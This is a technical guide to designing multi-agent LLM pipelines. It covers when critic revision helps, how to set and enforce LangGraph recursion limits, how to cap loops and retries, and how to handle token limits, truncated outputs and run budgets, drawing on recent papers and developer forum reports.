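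The critic's effect on Qwen3 depended on how good the answer already was. In one run, its 33 weakest answers rose from 1.20 to 1.48 on average, while its four strongest fell from 4.67 to 3.64. This fits the threshold argument, although scores grouped this way tend to move towards the average in any second run. That tendency alone is a weaker explanation for GPT-OSS-120B's results, because its strong answers also improved slightly.

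The form of the criticism may also matter. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) describes Verbal Process Supervision, in which a supervisor model labels each step of a solution as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The generator then revises the faulty steps and keeps the rest. The run ends when the supervisor finds no more errors or after a set number of rounds, which Chen varied from one to four.

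In one example, the supervisor approved four steps of a counting problem and explained that the fifth counted one element twice. The generator fixed that step and got the right answer. When the supervisor criticised only the final answer, the generator abandoned a sound method and made a new mistake.

The next table compares the two kinds of criticism. The generator and supervisor were both versions of GPT-5.4, with the supervisor on a higher reasoning setting.

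| Percentage correct | Generator alone | Majority vote of five answers | Criticism of the final answer | Criticism of each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 92.8 | 89.9 | 86.4 | 94.9 |
| Competition maths | 26.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| Programming | not reported | 41.7 | 37.9 | 50.0 |

Criticism of each step did better on all three tests, by 8.5 to 12.1 percentage points. But each result comes from a single run, and Chen picked the best number of rounds for each test after seeing the scores. With one round, step-by-step criticism scored 87.9% on the science questions, below the generator alone. The 63-point gain in maths is also less impressive because a majority vote with no critic reached almost the same score. Voting rarely helps a model much when it is wrong three times out of four, so the generator's score of 26.7% may understate its ability.

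Results with other models were mixed. Across the 11 pairs with a score for the generator alone, step-by-step criticism raised the score in six and lowered it in five, even at the best number of rounds. Chen reports a correlation of 0.90 between the gain and the supervisor's lead over the generator, but the 11 listed pairs give only about 0.64, and the largest gain came from a pair whose supervisor had no lead. A stronger supervisor does not guarantee improvement. When GLM-5.1 supervised the weaker Nemotron-3-Super, accuracy on the science questions fell from 79.2% to 61.1%.

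### Vetoes against criteria set in advance

Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, argue for giving critics a full veto. Their system analyses financial data for customers of their company, Isotopes AI. A planner writes acceptance criteria before the work begins, and the user approves the plan. Other agents then write code, a separate program runs it, and critics compare the results with the criteria. The critics usually run on models from a different company than the code-writing agents' models, to reduce the chance that both make the same mistake. Rejected work is redone under the same plan, and repeated rejections bring in the user.

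Of 522 customer sessions, 130 passed every critic the first time. Another 351 passed after one or more retries, nearly all of which followed objections from the critic that checks code. Users rejected the result in the remaining 41, so the reported success rate is 92.1%.

That rate measures user acceptance, and users can miss errors too. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also assume that all 392 sessions with a rejection contained an error, although they couldn't measure how often critics rejected good work. The real benefit of the veto could therefore be much smaller than the rise from 130 accepted sessions to 481.

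Retries used 38.6% of the credits in those 392 sessions, adding about 63% to the cost of the first attempts. The 109 sessions with at least six extra attempts accounted for 68% of all retry spending. A cap of five extra attempts would have saved part of that, but the paper doesn't report how many of the long sessions ended well.

In a smaller test, the system had to find a $40 discrepancy between nine invoices and an expense report. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 6 of 10 for a single agent, but took 4.2 minutes instead of one or two. With so few trials, the difference in success rates could be due to chance. When asked to verify its own correct answer, the single agent switched to a wrong one in three of five trials.

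The invoice task also shows why criteria set in advance are useful. The critic sent work back because invoice numbers, dates or totals were missing, and one set of invoices needed four attempts. A schema validator could detect those gaps with very little compute. Letting the validator trigger these revisions may therefore provide some of the veto's benefit, with the critic handling only what the validator can't check.

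### Does the reviewer need something to verify?

Agachan and colleagues propose that letting a manager send work back helps only when the manager can verify something. For short reports, they recommend a flat sequence, with revisions triggered by events such as a missing section or a failed fact check. Their experiment can't test this rule, because the laptop specifications were the only part a program could check, and 85 of the 86 reports already had all of them correct, which left almost nothing for a manager to fix.

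The programming results from Verbal Process Supervision fit the rule. Programs are easy to test, but the supervisor read them without running them. For the three pairs with a baseline, the best scores fell from 70–79% to 15–41%. Drops that large may have other causes, such as faulty formatting, but they suggest that a checkable task isn't enough if the reviewer never runs the check.

Other results count against a strict version of the rule. The late critic helped GPT-OSS-120B on open-ended biology questions with no verifier. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reproduces results from 2023 in which GPT-4 criticised and revised its own work. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies beat the originals by 74.6% to 25.4%, while its score for making programs faster rose only from 27.3 to 36.0. Newer models may gain less from such revision, but a critic's opinion alone can evidently improve some kinds of writing.

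A verifier can also be wrong. *ExeCRE* (2026) found that two earlier methods for correcting code often flagged correct programs as wrong. One of them, which relied on tests written by a model, ended with lower accuracy than the original programs. The Leiden critic's fact-checking tool measures how closely a claim resembles the source text, so it could approve a claim that uses the source's words but reverses its meaning.

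The threshold covers these cases better than a rule about verification alone. Revision raises accuracy when it corrects more answers than it spoils. A good verifier makes that more likely by reducing the number of answers spoiled, and weak first drafts can do so by leaving more to correct. There is still little direct evidence for verifiers in agent teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, whose paper mainly audits published comparisons, lists them as promising but not established by the audited studies.

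### Setting the reviewer's power

A designer can measure whether forced revision helps before enabling it:

1. Run the pipeline on a sample of tasks with known answers, and save the draft before and after each revision.
2. Count the wrong answers that became right and the right answers that became wrong.
3. Separate changes of content from repairs of format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that format repairs can be mistaken for better answers and can even reverse a result.
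4. Allow a round of forced revision only if it corrects clearly more than it spoils, by enough to justify its cost. Test a second round in the same way.

If most of the gain comes from format repairs, an ordinary program can probably make them with less compute. The sample also has to contain enough errors to estimate how often the critic corrects one. If 90 of 100 first drafts are right, that estimate depends on only ten cases, and a measured rate of 30% would have a margin of error of almost 30 percentage points.

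Open-ended work has no answer key, but a blind judge like the one that decides when to stop a search can compare the old and new drafts. The pipeline can then keep the old draft unless the new one is clearly better, which would also protect a good first draft from needless hedging. The reviewer should request changes only to the faulty part. In the pump list, the reviewer would send back only the entry "delivers no water", and an ordinary program would copy the other entries unchanged.

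## Setting step and recursion limits

A pipeline can run indefinitely if a critic never approves or a supervisor never ends the run, so it needs a limit that doesn't depend on the agents' judgement. The safest arrangement uses two limits. The pipeline returns an answer after a fixed number of rounds, and the framework's step limit stops the run only if the first limit fails. Setting the step limit requires knowing what the framework counts as a step.

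### How LangGraph counts steps

LangGraph's recursion limit counts super-steps, and nodes that run in parallel share one super-step. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer, nirgi, described a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that finished under a limit of 50. Another user, pawel-twardziak, explained that the agent often called several tools at once and each batch took one step, so 17 model calls with 16 batches between them took about 33 steps.

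Code attached to an agent can use steps too. In LangChain's prebuilt agent, a hook that runs before or after each model call becomes a node of its own and takes a step every time. A hook that wraps the call takes none. The reply gives a formula for the number of model calls N that fit under a limit L:

N ≤ (L − a)/(m + 2)

Here a is the number of hooks that execute once per run, and m is the number that execute with every model call. With a limit of 25 and no hooks, the agent can make 12 model calls. With one hook before each call and one after, the agent can make only six, so adding two logging hooks could halve the length of a run.

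### What a limit of 25 allows

A round takes two steps in the pump loop and four in the supervised pump team. The team's supervisor needs one more step to end the run. If the agents and their tools are separate nodes in the same graph, each tool call adds two steps, one to run the tool and one for the agent to read the result.

| Design | Steps per round | Full rounds within 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
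| Two-agent loop | 2 | 12 |
| Supervised team | 4 | 6 |
| Supervised team, three tool calls at once | 6 | 4 |
| Supervised team, three tool calls in sequence | 10 | 2 |

Letting an agent request its three tools together doubles the number of rounds from two to four. This works only if no call needs another's result.

Two of the team's rows use all 25 steps, and it is unclear whether those runs would finish. LangChain's *Graph API overview* documents an error when a run exceeds the limit, which suggests that step 25 is allowed. It also describes the graph's starting point as a virtual entry, but pawel-twardziak's count includes one step for the start, which would bring six rounds to 26. A developer can check the installed version by running a chain of empty nodes and adding more until the error appears. It is still better to plan a run that never needs the last step.

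### Nested graphs keep their own count

A worker that uses many tools can run as a separate graph inside the main one. The worker is a single node in the main graph, so each call to it takes one step there. Steps inside the nested graph are counted separately. Moving the three tool calls into nested graphs would restore the team's six rounds.

When workers are nested graphs with their own step limits, the limit on the main graph is a much poorer guide to the total work. Six rounds include twelve worker calls, so if each nested graph can take 25 steps, the workers can take 300 steps in addition to the supervisor's 13. Another level of nesting multiplies the total again. Ordinary code inside a node can also add work that the limit doesn't count, because a function that calls a model fifty times in a loop still runs within one super-step.

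### Which default applies

Most current sources give 25 as LangGraph's default recursion limit. *Graph API overview* lists it for JavaScript, and LangChain's *recursion_limit* lists it for Python. LangChain's coding agent rejects any limit below 25, and LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* describes that minimum as matching LangGraph's default.

The default may also be higher in recent Python releases. A tutorial for LangGraph 1.2, krishnaik.in's *When a loop will not stop*, describes it as high enough that a sensible program never reaches it. A limit of 25 hardly fits that description, because a supervised team would exceed it in its seventh round. The release notes in *github langchain-ai/langchain langchain==1.2.14* list a changed recursion limit for the prebuilt agent but give no number. However, LangChain's *Changelog*, which runs to September 2026, mentions no change to the default.

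A developer can avoid the uncertainty by passing a limit explicitly with every run, since setting it elsewhere may not work. In the forum post *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf described attaching a limit of 100 when building the graph. The limit worked locally, but the deployed application still stopped at 25, and setting an environment variable didn't help. A small test graph built to hit the limit can show whether the deployed application uses the intended number.

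### What a stopped run leaves behind

If a run exceeds the limit, a program that only waits for the result receives a GraphRecursionError and no answer, even if the agents had almost finished.

A program can keep the work from a run that hits its limit in two ways. It can stream the run, which means receiving the full state after each step, and keep the latest copy. Or it can use a checkpointer, a component that saves the state at the end of every super-step. The program can then read the last saved state or resume the run from there with a higher limit.

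The saved state may lack the part the caller wants. LangChain's prebuilt agent produces its structured answer only in its final turn, so a run that stops earlier leaves messages and tool results but not that answer. If the pump team stopped early, it might leave a draft and a list of objections but no finished table.

Stopping a run also can't undo its effects outside the graph, such as an email a worker has already sent. According to the krishnaik.in tutorial, LangGraph abandons the run so that nothing is left half applied, but this can be true only of the graph's own state. LangChain warns that a retry reruns the whole node from the beginning, including any payment or message it had already sent. In a nested design, restarting a stopped sub-team could therefore send the same email twice. An idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request, prevents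 this if the service supports it.

### Limits in other systems

The same limit can allow very different amounts of work in different systems. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe et al., 2026) tested three kinds of agent with deliberately faulty tools. The limits were 40 rounds for a plan-and-execute agent, 40 turns for an agent built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, and 25 super-steps for a LangChain agent. A turn in the OpenAI SDK covers one model call and the tool calls that follow, so that agent could make 40 model calls, while the LangChain agent could make about 12.

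The tighter limit doesn't seem to have decided the results, because the two largest falls in completion rate with faults, to 88% and 91%, were in the other two systems. Iannillo and colleagues also gave every task a 3,000-second timeout. This matters because an agent waiting for a tool that never responds stays in the same step, so a step limit can't stop it.

Many coding agents can't rely on a framework's default limits. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and found that none runs on LangGraph or another general-purpose agent framework. Their developers wrote the main loops themselves, so they also have to define the stop conditions.

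The smallest of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, and its only safety controls are a step limit and a cost limit. Barbaste and colleagues note that its reported scores on a standard software benchmark are still in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The cost limit controls the growing expense of resending the history, while the step limit stops a long series of cheap calls that would take hours to use up the budget.

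### Loops that no limit covers

A limit protects a pipeline only if it counts the part that repeats. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model, a tool or another agent without an effective limit. Their scanner flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. The last column of the table gives a suggested limit for each kind of loop.

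| What repeats | Confirmed loops | Projects | A limit that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejection | 17 | 10 | Attempts per request |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 | Model or tool calls per task |
| Conversation between agents | 14 | 13 | Turns per conversation |
| A cycle in the workflow | 9 | 8 | Steps per run |
| Messages fed back into the system | 7 | 2 | Times one message can return |
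| Delegation, or an evaluator restarting an agent | 5 | 4 | Restarts of the whole agent |

One of the retry loops was in a planner that asked a model for a plan. If the program couldn't parse the reply, the code ignored the error and asked again. It also asked again if the plan was rejected. Because the code didn't count attempts, a model that kept producing the same malformed plan would have kept the loop running.

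An NVIDIA example of a virtual assistant used another loop to handle empty replies. If the model returned neither text nor a tool call, the program added a message asking for a real answer and called the model again. The loop ended only when the model gave a usable reply. Each failed attempt lengthened the history, moving the agent closer to its context limit.

Projects built with LangGraph accounted for 23 of the 68 loops, even though LangGraph has a recursion limit. This can happen when the loop sits inside a node. If the virtual assistant's function runs as a LangGraph node, all its retries happen within one super-step, so they don't count toward the recursion limit.

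A limit can also cover too little of the run. Hou and colleagues give the example of an evaluator that sends work back to an agent with a cap on its turns. If the cap is ten, each attempt stops after ten turns, but the evaluator can keep starting new attempts, so the number of attempts needs a cap as well.

Only 0.7% of the projects searched were affected, but this figure is a poor estimate of how often pipelines get stuck. The scan looked for loops visible in Python code and treated a framework's default limit as sufficient. It excluded agents that keep working without making progress if the code shows no sign of the problem. A generator and a critic could therefore repeat the same disagreement up to a limit of 1,000 steps without appearing in the results. The researchers also counted a fault as "confirmed" if they found it by reading the code, so they did not have to see the loop run away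 in use.

### Choosing and enforcing the limits

A designer can set the limits in six steps:

1. Count the steps in the longest run worth paying for, including sequential tool calls, hooks and the supervisor's final step.
2. Give each loop its own cap, counted in whatever that loop repeats. Cap retries separately from rounds.
3. Reserve steps for a final answer, and start another round only if both the round and the answer will fit.
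4. Set the framework's limit above this total by at least one round, and pass it with every run.
5. Catch the error at the boundary of each sub-team, so that one stopped sub-team doesn't end the whole run.
6. Save the state after every step, and mark any result from a stopped run as partial.

A pump team capped at six rounds needs 24 steps for the rounds, one for the final answer, and possibly one more to start, for a total of up to 26. Adding a spare round of four steps gives a limit of 30, which the team should reach only if its own cap fails.

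If the limit has to stay at 25, the team should stop after five rounds. By then it has used 20 or 21 steps, and a sixth round plus the answer would need five more. A Python graph can check this while it runs by reading LangChain's *RemainingSteps*, which holds the number of steps left. The final step can be an ordinary program that returns the latest draft with any unresolved objections, without another model call.

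LangChain's prebuilt agent also has optional caps on model calls and tool calls that can end a run without an error. These caps count calls, not steps, so four tool calls made at once use four of the tool-call allowance but only one step. In the forum thread, pawel-twardziak recommends choosing these caps according to what the product needs and setting the recursion limit at five to ten times the expected worst case. That much room is reasonable only if the caps cover every loop, because any loop they miss can run until it reaches the recursion limit.

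#### Retries and timeouts

LangGraph reruns a failed node within the same step, so the step limit doesn't count retries and they need their own cap. Caps multiply across levels. If a supervisor can start a sub-team three times, and each worker can try a failing request three times, one bad request can run nine times.

Since version 1.2, released in May 2026, LangGraph's Python edition has let developers limit how long a node can run. One setting caps the total time of each attempt, and another stops an attempt that has shown no activity for a set period. The clock restarts with each attempt, so a 60-second limit with three attempts allows three minutes, plus any pauses between attempts. These timeouts work only for nodes written as asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits.

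#### Stopping one sub-team without losing the rest

When a nested graph hits its recursion limit, the error passes to the main graph's node that contains the nested graph. Unless something catches the error there, the whole run fails. In *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer with this problem wanted the main agent to retry with different settings, switch to a safer path, or record the error and continue.

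LangGraph 1.2 also added error handlers for Python, which can do all three. A handler runs after any retries have failed, and it can update the shared state and choose the next node. The default retry rule should not restart a sub-team that has reached its limit, because LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* lists the resulting error as a type of Python's RecursionError, which the rule excludes. A custom rule that retries every error would restart the sub-team from the beginning, probably with the same result.

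The handler can keep the run going, but the sub-team's work may still be missing because LangGraph discards whatever a failed node was about to add to the main graph's state. To keep the partial work, the node can stream the sub-team's progress, catch the error itself and return the last state it received. This also works in JavaScript, which lacks the new handlers. Developers who use handlers have to set them up in each nested graph, because it doesn't inherit the main graph's defaults.

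When a sub-team returns a partial result, it should report which limit ended the work, how many rounds it finished and what remains. For the pump, it might return eight reviewed seal failures and a note that the bearings have not been reviewed. The supervisor could then accept the list or assign the bearings as a smaller task. Resending the same task unchanged creates a new loop between the supervisor and the sub-team, so the number of resends also needs a cap.

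A run sometimes has to stop early for outside reasons, such as a server restart. LangGraph 1.2 can finish the current step, save a checkpoint and then stop. A program could use the same feature to enforce a deadline for the whole run. The feature won't interrupt a call already in progress, so enforcing a strict deadline also requires a way to cancel that call.

### When to raise the limit

Raising the limit makes sense when the planned work needs more steps and the run was still making progress when it stopped. A supervised team that should complete ten rounds needs at least 41 steps, so a limit of 25 is too low. LangChain advises developers to look for an unintended cycle first and to raise the limit for complex graphs. The krishnaik.in tutorial says raising it is almost never the fix. That is good advice for the tutorial's example, a loop with no exit, but too strict for a large team.

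The last few saved states usually show which case applies. If each round added valid items or resolved objections, the designer can raise the limit and resume from the checkpoint without rerunning the earlier steps. If the same objection or tool call keeps returning, more steps will only prolong the loop, and the fix is to change the exit condition, the instructions or the tools.

Cost also rises faster than the limit. The next table shows this for the supervised team from the cost estimates, assuming a shared history, no caching, Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices and a run that continues until it reaches the limit.

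| Step limit | Worker calls | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 240,000 | $0.60 |
| 50 | 24 | 823,000 | $1.88 |
| 100 | 49 | 3.1 million | $6.77 |
| 250 | 124 | 19.1 million | $39 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 301 million | $608 |

LangChain's troubleshooting example uses a limit of 1,000. That allows 40 times as many steps as a limit of 25, but a loop that uses them all costs about 1,000 times as much as one stopped at 25. Near-perfect caching would reduce the cost from $608 to about $38, but the run would still take almost four hours at the speeds assumed earlier. A high limit adds no cost when a run ends early, so the only risk is from runs that fail to stop.

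A small trial can show whether a higher limit is worth paying for. Suppose 10 of 100 runs stop at 25 steps, and the designer resumes them all with a limit of 50. The extension costs at most $1.28 per run, or $12.80 in total. If eight of the ten produce an acceptable list, each extra success costs at most $1.60. If only one does, that success could cost the full $12.80, and the other nine runs probably need a different fix.

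## Handling token caps and truncated outputs

A run can stay within its step limit and still lose work because its calls can run out of tokens. Four different limits can cause this, and a fix for one may not help with another. For example, raising the output cap doesn't help when a conversation is too long for the context window.

| Ceiling | What counts towards it | What happens at the ceiling |
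|---|---|---|
| Context window: what one call can read | Instructions, tool definitions, history and the new output | An error, or a reply that ignores instructions the software has dropped |
| Output cap: what one call can write | Visible text and hidden reasoning | A list that stops partway, or malformed JSON that triggers a retry |
| Room for hidden reasoning | Reasoning, which usually shares the output cap | An empty or very short reply that still costs money |
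| Run budget: what all the calls together may spend | Tokens or dollars, depending on the product | A paused run, or an agent that finishes early |

JSON is a text format for structured data, and most programs can't read it if the closing brackets are missing.

Fine-grained outputs reach the output cap sooner because they contain more items and each item is longer. Listing 12 pump failures at 50 tokens each takes 600 tokens, while listing 60 at 150 tokens each takes 9,000. Long shared histories fill the context window because each agent reads what all the others wrote.

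### When the history outgrows the context window

Most current Claude models can read up to one million tokens and write up to 128,000 in one request, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. The supervised pump team adds 2,400 tokens a round, so its messages alone would take more than 400 rounds to fill that window. At the average of 14,319 tokens per call reported in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, about 70 tool results would fill it, and about 14 would fill the 200,000-token window of older Claude models. Recent Claude models also keep their earlier reasoning in the history by default.

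Models with smaller context windows exceed them more often. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), which tests how models explore a space over many turns, 29.5% of Gemma-4's interactive episodes exceeded its context limit. A local server can also set a limit far below what the model supports. Ollama's *Context length* gives a default of 4,000 tokens on machines with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, but recommends at least 64,000 for agents. The input to the pump loop's third call is 4,000 tokens, which would fill that default before the model writes anything.

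Anthropic rejects a prompt that is longer than the context window. OpenAI does the same by default, but developers can choose a setting that silently drops items from the beginning of the conversation instead. In the pump team, the task and the note that the pump runs submerged would be at the beginning. In the forum post *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, one developer reported that this setting cut any input above about 75,000 tokens, well below the models' limits. This is a single report, but developers can check for the problem by comparing the number of tokens sent with the number billed.

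*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and sorts the failures of agent systems into 36 types. It reports that when a multi-agent discussion exceeds the token limit, early instructions, safety checks and other agents' main points can disappear without warning. The agents then repeat themselves, contradict one another or drift from the goal, because they no longer have access to what the others contributed. The review doesn't report how often this happens, and the Anthropic and OpenAI services return an error by default rather than dropping text silently. The risk is greatest when a developer turns on automatic truncation or writes code that trims old messages.

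Even when an agent's history fits in the context window, the agent may overlook an instruction in its prompt. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context grows.

### A list that stops at item 53

If the pump generator must return 60 failures at 150 tokens each, the full list needs 9,000 tokens. With an output cap of 8,000 tokens, the call stops after 53 complete items and a third of the 54th.

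If the list is plain text, the program may pass it to the critic as if it were finished. The critic may then approve it, because nothing in the 53 items shows that seven more were coming. If the generator worked through the pump part by part, all seven missing items may concern the last part, such as the motor.

If the critic does detect the gap, asking for a full rewrite won't help, because the new list will stop at the same place. Asking for more detail widens the gap. At 170 tokens per item, only 47 items fit, so the revision would omit six more failures.

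If the list is JSON, the missing brackets may make all 53 items unreadable. Each time the program resends the same request, it uses another 8,000 output tokens, which costs 8 cents and takes almost three minutes at the prices and speed assumed earlier. The developer may see only an invalid JSON error and might rewrite the formatting instructions when the problem is the token cap. The program should therefore check for truncation before each retry, in addition to limiting the number of retries.

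### When reasoning uses up the reply

Hidden reasoning uses up part of the output cap, leaving less room for visible text. If the pump generator reasons for 3,000 tokens before it starts the list, only 33 items fit, and if it reasons for 8,000, the reply is empty. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a call may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and the developer pays for them even if no visible text follows. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first testing a model.

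In *Recursive Agentic Reasoning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often three reasoning models returned empty replies on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used up its 16,000-token budget and returned no text for 51.2% of the questions. MiniMax-M3 also returned empty replies on some benchmarks, but Qwen3.6-plus never did, so the problem depends on the model as well as the cap.

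Most test programs score an empty reply as a wrong answer, which can make a model look less capable than it is. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a training experiment in which 65.3% of answers at one checkpoint hit a 2,048-token cap. Accuracy on the answers that finished rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, yet the training method looked like the most harmful in the study. This rise probably overstates the improvement, since answers to easier problems are more likely to finish within the cap.

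Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to send the model its unfinished reasoning and ask for a final answer. They did not measure the effect of this step separately, but they found that sampling five answers and taking the most common non-empty one raised accuracy by an average of 5.98 points across 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain was 7.4 points in the ten combinations with empty replies and 2.5 points in the four without them, which suggests that much of the benefit came from recovering missing answers.

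Sampling again takes a lot of compute, though, and often fails on the same questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek still returned nothing for 32.2% of questions after five samples. If every question had the same 51.2% chance of an empty reply, that figure would be 3.5%. Every sample was supposed to include a request for a final answer, so that request must also have failed often on these questions, unless some samples skipped it.

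*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) did measure that remedy. It tested a medical model on 217 pairs of similar cases with different diagnoses, and counted a pair as correct only if both diagnoses were right. The model had 3,000 tokens to reason and answer. If it gave no readable answer, a second call ended the reasoning and asked for a diagnosis in up to 512 tokens.

| | Pairs with both diagnoses right |
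|---|---|
| Answering without reasoning | 53.5% |
| Reasoning, first call only | 45.2% |
| Reasoning, with a program reading the last stated diagnosis | 59.4% |
| Reasoning, with a second call asking for the answer | 63.6% |

With only the first call, reasoning appeared to hurt accuracy. But in 75 of the 94 calls that failed to answer, the unfinished reasoning already contained a diagnosis. The second call kept that diagnosis in 67 cases and changed it in eight. One change replaced a wrong diagnosis of arthritis with the correct one, bone cancer. Another made a correct answer wrong by dropping a clotting disorder from a diagnosis of bleeding after birth.

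### A budget for the whole run

A long run also needs an overall budget, because a cap on each call doesn't limit the number of calls. Some budgets are only advice to the model. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that Claude sees as it works, so that it can summarise its findings before the tokens run out. Claude can exceed this budget, and only the output cap on each call is enforced.

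The countdown also differs from the bill because it counts each tool result and each piece of Claude's output only once, even though later calls resend them. In Anthropic's example, Claude uses 19,000 tokens of the budget over three calls, but reads about 20,800 tokens and writes 15,000.

A task budget doesn't cover a whole pipeline either. It covers one agent's work on one message, including tool calls, and resets with each new message that doesn't contain tool results. If the pump program sends each draft and review as a new message, every worker call gets the full budget again. The program therefore has to add up spending across its agents or use a budget that the provider enforces. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes one for Anthropic's managed agents that tracks the cost of every thread in a session and pauses the session at a set dollar amount, after which the developer can raise the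 cap and continue.

### Reading the stop reason

The first step is to find out why each call ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate values for a finished reply, a reply that hit the output cap and one that filled the context window. If the prompt is too long, the API returns an error instead. OpenAI marks an unfinished reply as incomplete but gives the same reason for the output cap and the context window, so the program has to check the token counts to tell them apart.

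Checking the stop reason has no downside, but the check is easy to leave out. One of Anthropic's code samples runs tools in a loop and returns any reply that doesn't request a tool as the final response. A developer who copied it unchanged would treat a truncated report as finished.

Claude can also return an empty reply without reaching a cap, because it sometimes ends its turn after a tool result. The stop reason then shows a normal ending, and a higher cap won't help. Anthropic advises removing any extra text after the tool results and, if that fails, sending a new message that asks Claude to continue.

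### Continuing or splitting the output

If the output cap ended the call, the program can raise the cap, ask the model to continue, or split the task. For the 60-item list, continuing from item 54 in a second call costs about 3 cents without caching, while starting again with a higher cap costs about 9 cents.

Raising the token cap works when the model was still making progress at the cutoff. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) reran truncated answers in stages, with caps of up to 6,144 tokens. Of the last 577 attempts, 515 finished, and 185 of the 8,640 tasks remained truncated at the end. In the medical study, however, raising the limit from 2,000 to 3,000 tokens produced only eight more answers in 434 cases. In the failed calls, the model often kept restating a diagnosis it had already chosen, so asking for the answer was more useful than allowing more reasoning.

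Continuing a truncated reply can damage the item where the two parts meet. If the reply was cut off during item 54, the model may repeat that item, leave part of it out or start a new JSON list. A program can avoid most of these errors by asking for one item per line, keeping the 53 complete lines and requesting the rest from item 54. Anthropic's sample code for continuing a reply makes up to three calls and then returns the text it has, even if it is incomplete, so the program should also check the last stop reason. A half-written tool call can't run, and Anthropic advises repeating that request with a higher cap.

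Splitting the list into two calls of 30 items avoids truncation. Each call needs 4,500 tokens, leaving 3,500 for reasoning under the same cap. The calls can run in parallel and finish in about 92 seconds, instead of 182 for one long call. But neither call has access to the other's items, so the lists may overlap or both omit a failure that involves two parts of the pump. Assigning different components to each call reduces the overlap, and a final check can look for missed failures that involve more than one component.

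Splitting a question is less promising than splitting a list. When Zhang and colleagues had models break each problem into sub-questions, accuracy rose by an average of only 0.94 points, while the number of calls roughly quadrupled.

### Passing summaries or files

If the context window is the problem, agents need to read less, because sending the same request again will fail in the same way. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first reduces the space reserved for the reply, then summarises the conversation if that isn't enough. Reserving less space makes a truncated reply more likely.

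A summary can leave out information the next agent needs, like the analyst's reasoning that Agha and Miqdad's supervisor failed to pass on. A designer can reduce this risk by copying fixed facts, such as the pump's operating conditions, into every prompt and summarising only the discussion. Readable summaries also help because a developer can check them for missing information, which isn't possible with OpenAI's built-in method because it produces a compressed record that people can't interpret.

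Zhou and colleagues list other ways to shorten a discussion, including using smaller groups, starting each round with a fresh history, and scoring messages so that the program removes the least important first. A fresh history would drop earlier decisions, so each round of the pump loop could start with the task, the current list and the objections the agents have already settled.

Saving a worker's output to a file preserves more than summarizing it. The worker can save its full list and pass on only the file's location and a short description, similar to the digests that shortened tool results by about 80% in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*. However, an agent may not open the file if the description omits the detail that shows it is relevant.

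Summarising can also reset a budget. If a developer's own code replaces old messages with a summary, Anthropic's task budget no longer counts the tokens spent on them. An agent that has used 45,000 of its 128,000 tokens would start again from 128,000 unless the code passes on the remaining amount.

### Giving each worker its own budget

A separate token budget for each worker stops one stuck worker from using up the tokens the others need, but it doesn't limit the whole run if the supervisor can keep adding workers. Docker argues for shared budgets in its agent software because, with separate budgets, a run that starts N workers could use N times the intended maximum.

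Fixed shares can also leave tokens unused while a worker runs out. Suppose three workers have 100,000 tokens each. The seal worker needs 140,000, and the bearing and motor workers need 60,000 each. Together they need 260,000 of the 300,000 available, but the seal worker stops 40,000 short while the other two leave 80,000 unused.

A safer arrangement combines a cap for each worker with a lower cap for the whole run, and lets the supervisor reassign unused tokens. The supervisor also needs tokens reserved for merging the results. This matters in Docker's software because an exhausted budget blocks model-written summaries, which the supervisor may need to fit the workers' results into its context.

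Anthropic recommends running a representative sample of tasks without a token budget, then setting the initial budget near the 99th percentile of the tokens they use. A designer can do this separately for each role, since a worker that reads long manuals may need far more tokens than one that rewrites a single entry.

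## Comparing a supervised team with a simpler loop

To earn its cost, a supervised team should beat two simpler designs on the designer's own tasks. One is a two-agent loop. The other is repeated sampling, in which a single agent attempts the same task several times independently. The comparison is fair only if the simpler designs may use at least as many resources as the team, and if every run counts, including those that never finish. A protocol for this has seven steps:

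1. Collect real tasks and decide how to score them. Set some aside for tuning, and spend the same effort on each design's prompts.
2. Choose which resource to match, such as cost or time, before looking at any results.
3. Give every design the same models, tools and verifier.
4. Measure what the team uses on the tuning tasks, then set the number of rounds and samples so that each simpler design uses at least as much.
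5. Run every design on every remaining task several times.
6. Score every run, and report the completion rate next to the score.
7. Compare the designs task by task. Keep the team only if its lead is larger than the normal variation between runs.

### What to hold equal

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's revision threshold helps decide when another review round is worthwhile. It is part of PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation), an evaluation method that tracks six resources for each design.

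| Resource | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Reasoning the models write before they answer |
| Total tokens | Everything the calls read and write |
| Cost | The bill in dollars |
| Latency | Time to the result, or the summed time of all calls |
| Independent samples | Separate attempts that a vote or merge combines |
| Tool and verifier calls | Searches, program runs and tests |

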